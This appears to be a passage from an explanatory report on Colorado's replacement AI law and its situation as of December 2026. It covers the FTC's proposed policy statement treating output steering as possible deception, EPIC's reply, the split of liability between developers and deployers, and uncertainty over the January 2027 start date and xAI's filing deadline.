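The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) soon criticized the replacement law too. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 1 July, names Colorado's revised law. The commission argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output in ways they would not reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law.

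Suppose a software maker finds that its hiring tool marks down women and adjusts it. The FTC might call that deceptive if customers expected unadjusted scores, although the agency has accepted that truthful statements about a model's aims might avoid the problem. Colorado's new law does not require the maker to adjust the tool, but it leaves the maker liable under existing discrimination law for its share of the fault.

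According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC objected that the new law, like the old one, would expose AI companies to liability for their customers' discriminatory outcomes. The section it cited, which divides fault between developers and deployers, had particularly pleased Furman in March.

The FTC also argued that federal law probably overrides state laws of this kind. EPIC (2026) replied on 31 July that the commission has no authority to override state laws and that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive. A policy statement cannot repeal a Colorado statute, and courts would have to settle the question if the commission or a company sued.

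### Where things stood in December 2026

The start date of 1 January 2027 still stood on 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan described it as the implementation deadline. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* that the law would take effect then "provided" the attorney general finished his rules in time. That condition does not appear in the General Assembly's summary or on the attorney general's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the rules were late, companies would therefore probably still have to comply from that date, with less guidance.

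There was also no sign by early December that xAI had filed its motion, and the filing deadline depends on the same rules. If Weiser adopts them on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file, four weeks after companies' duties begin.
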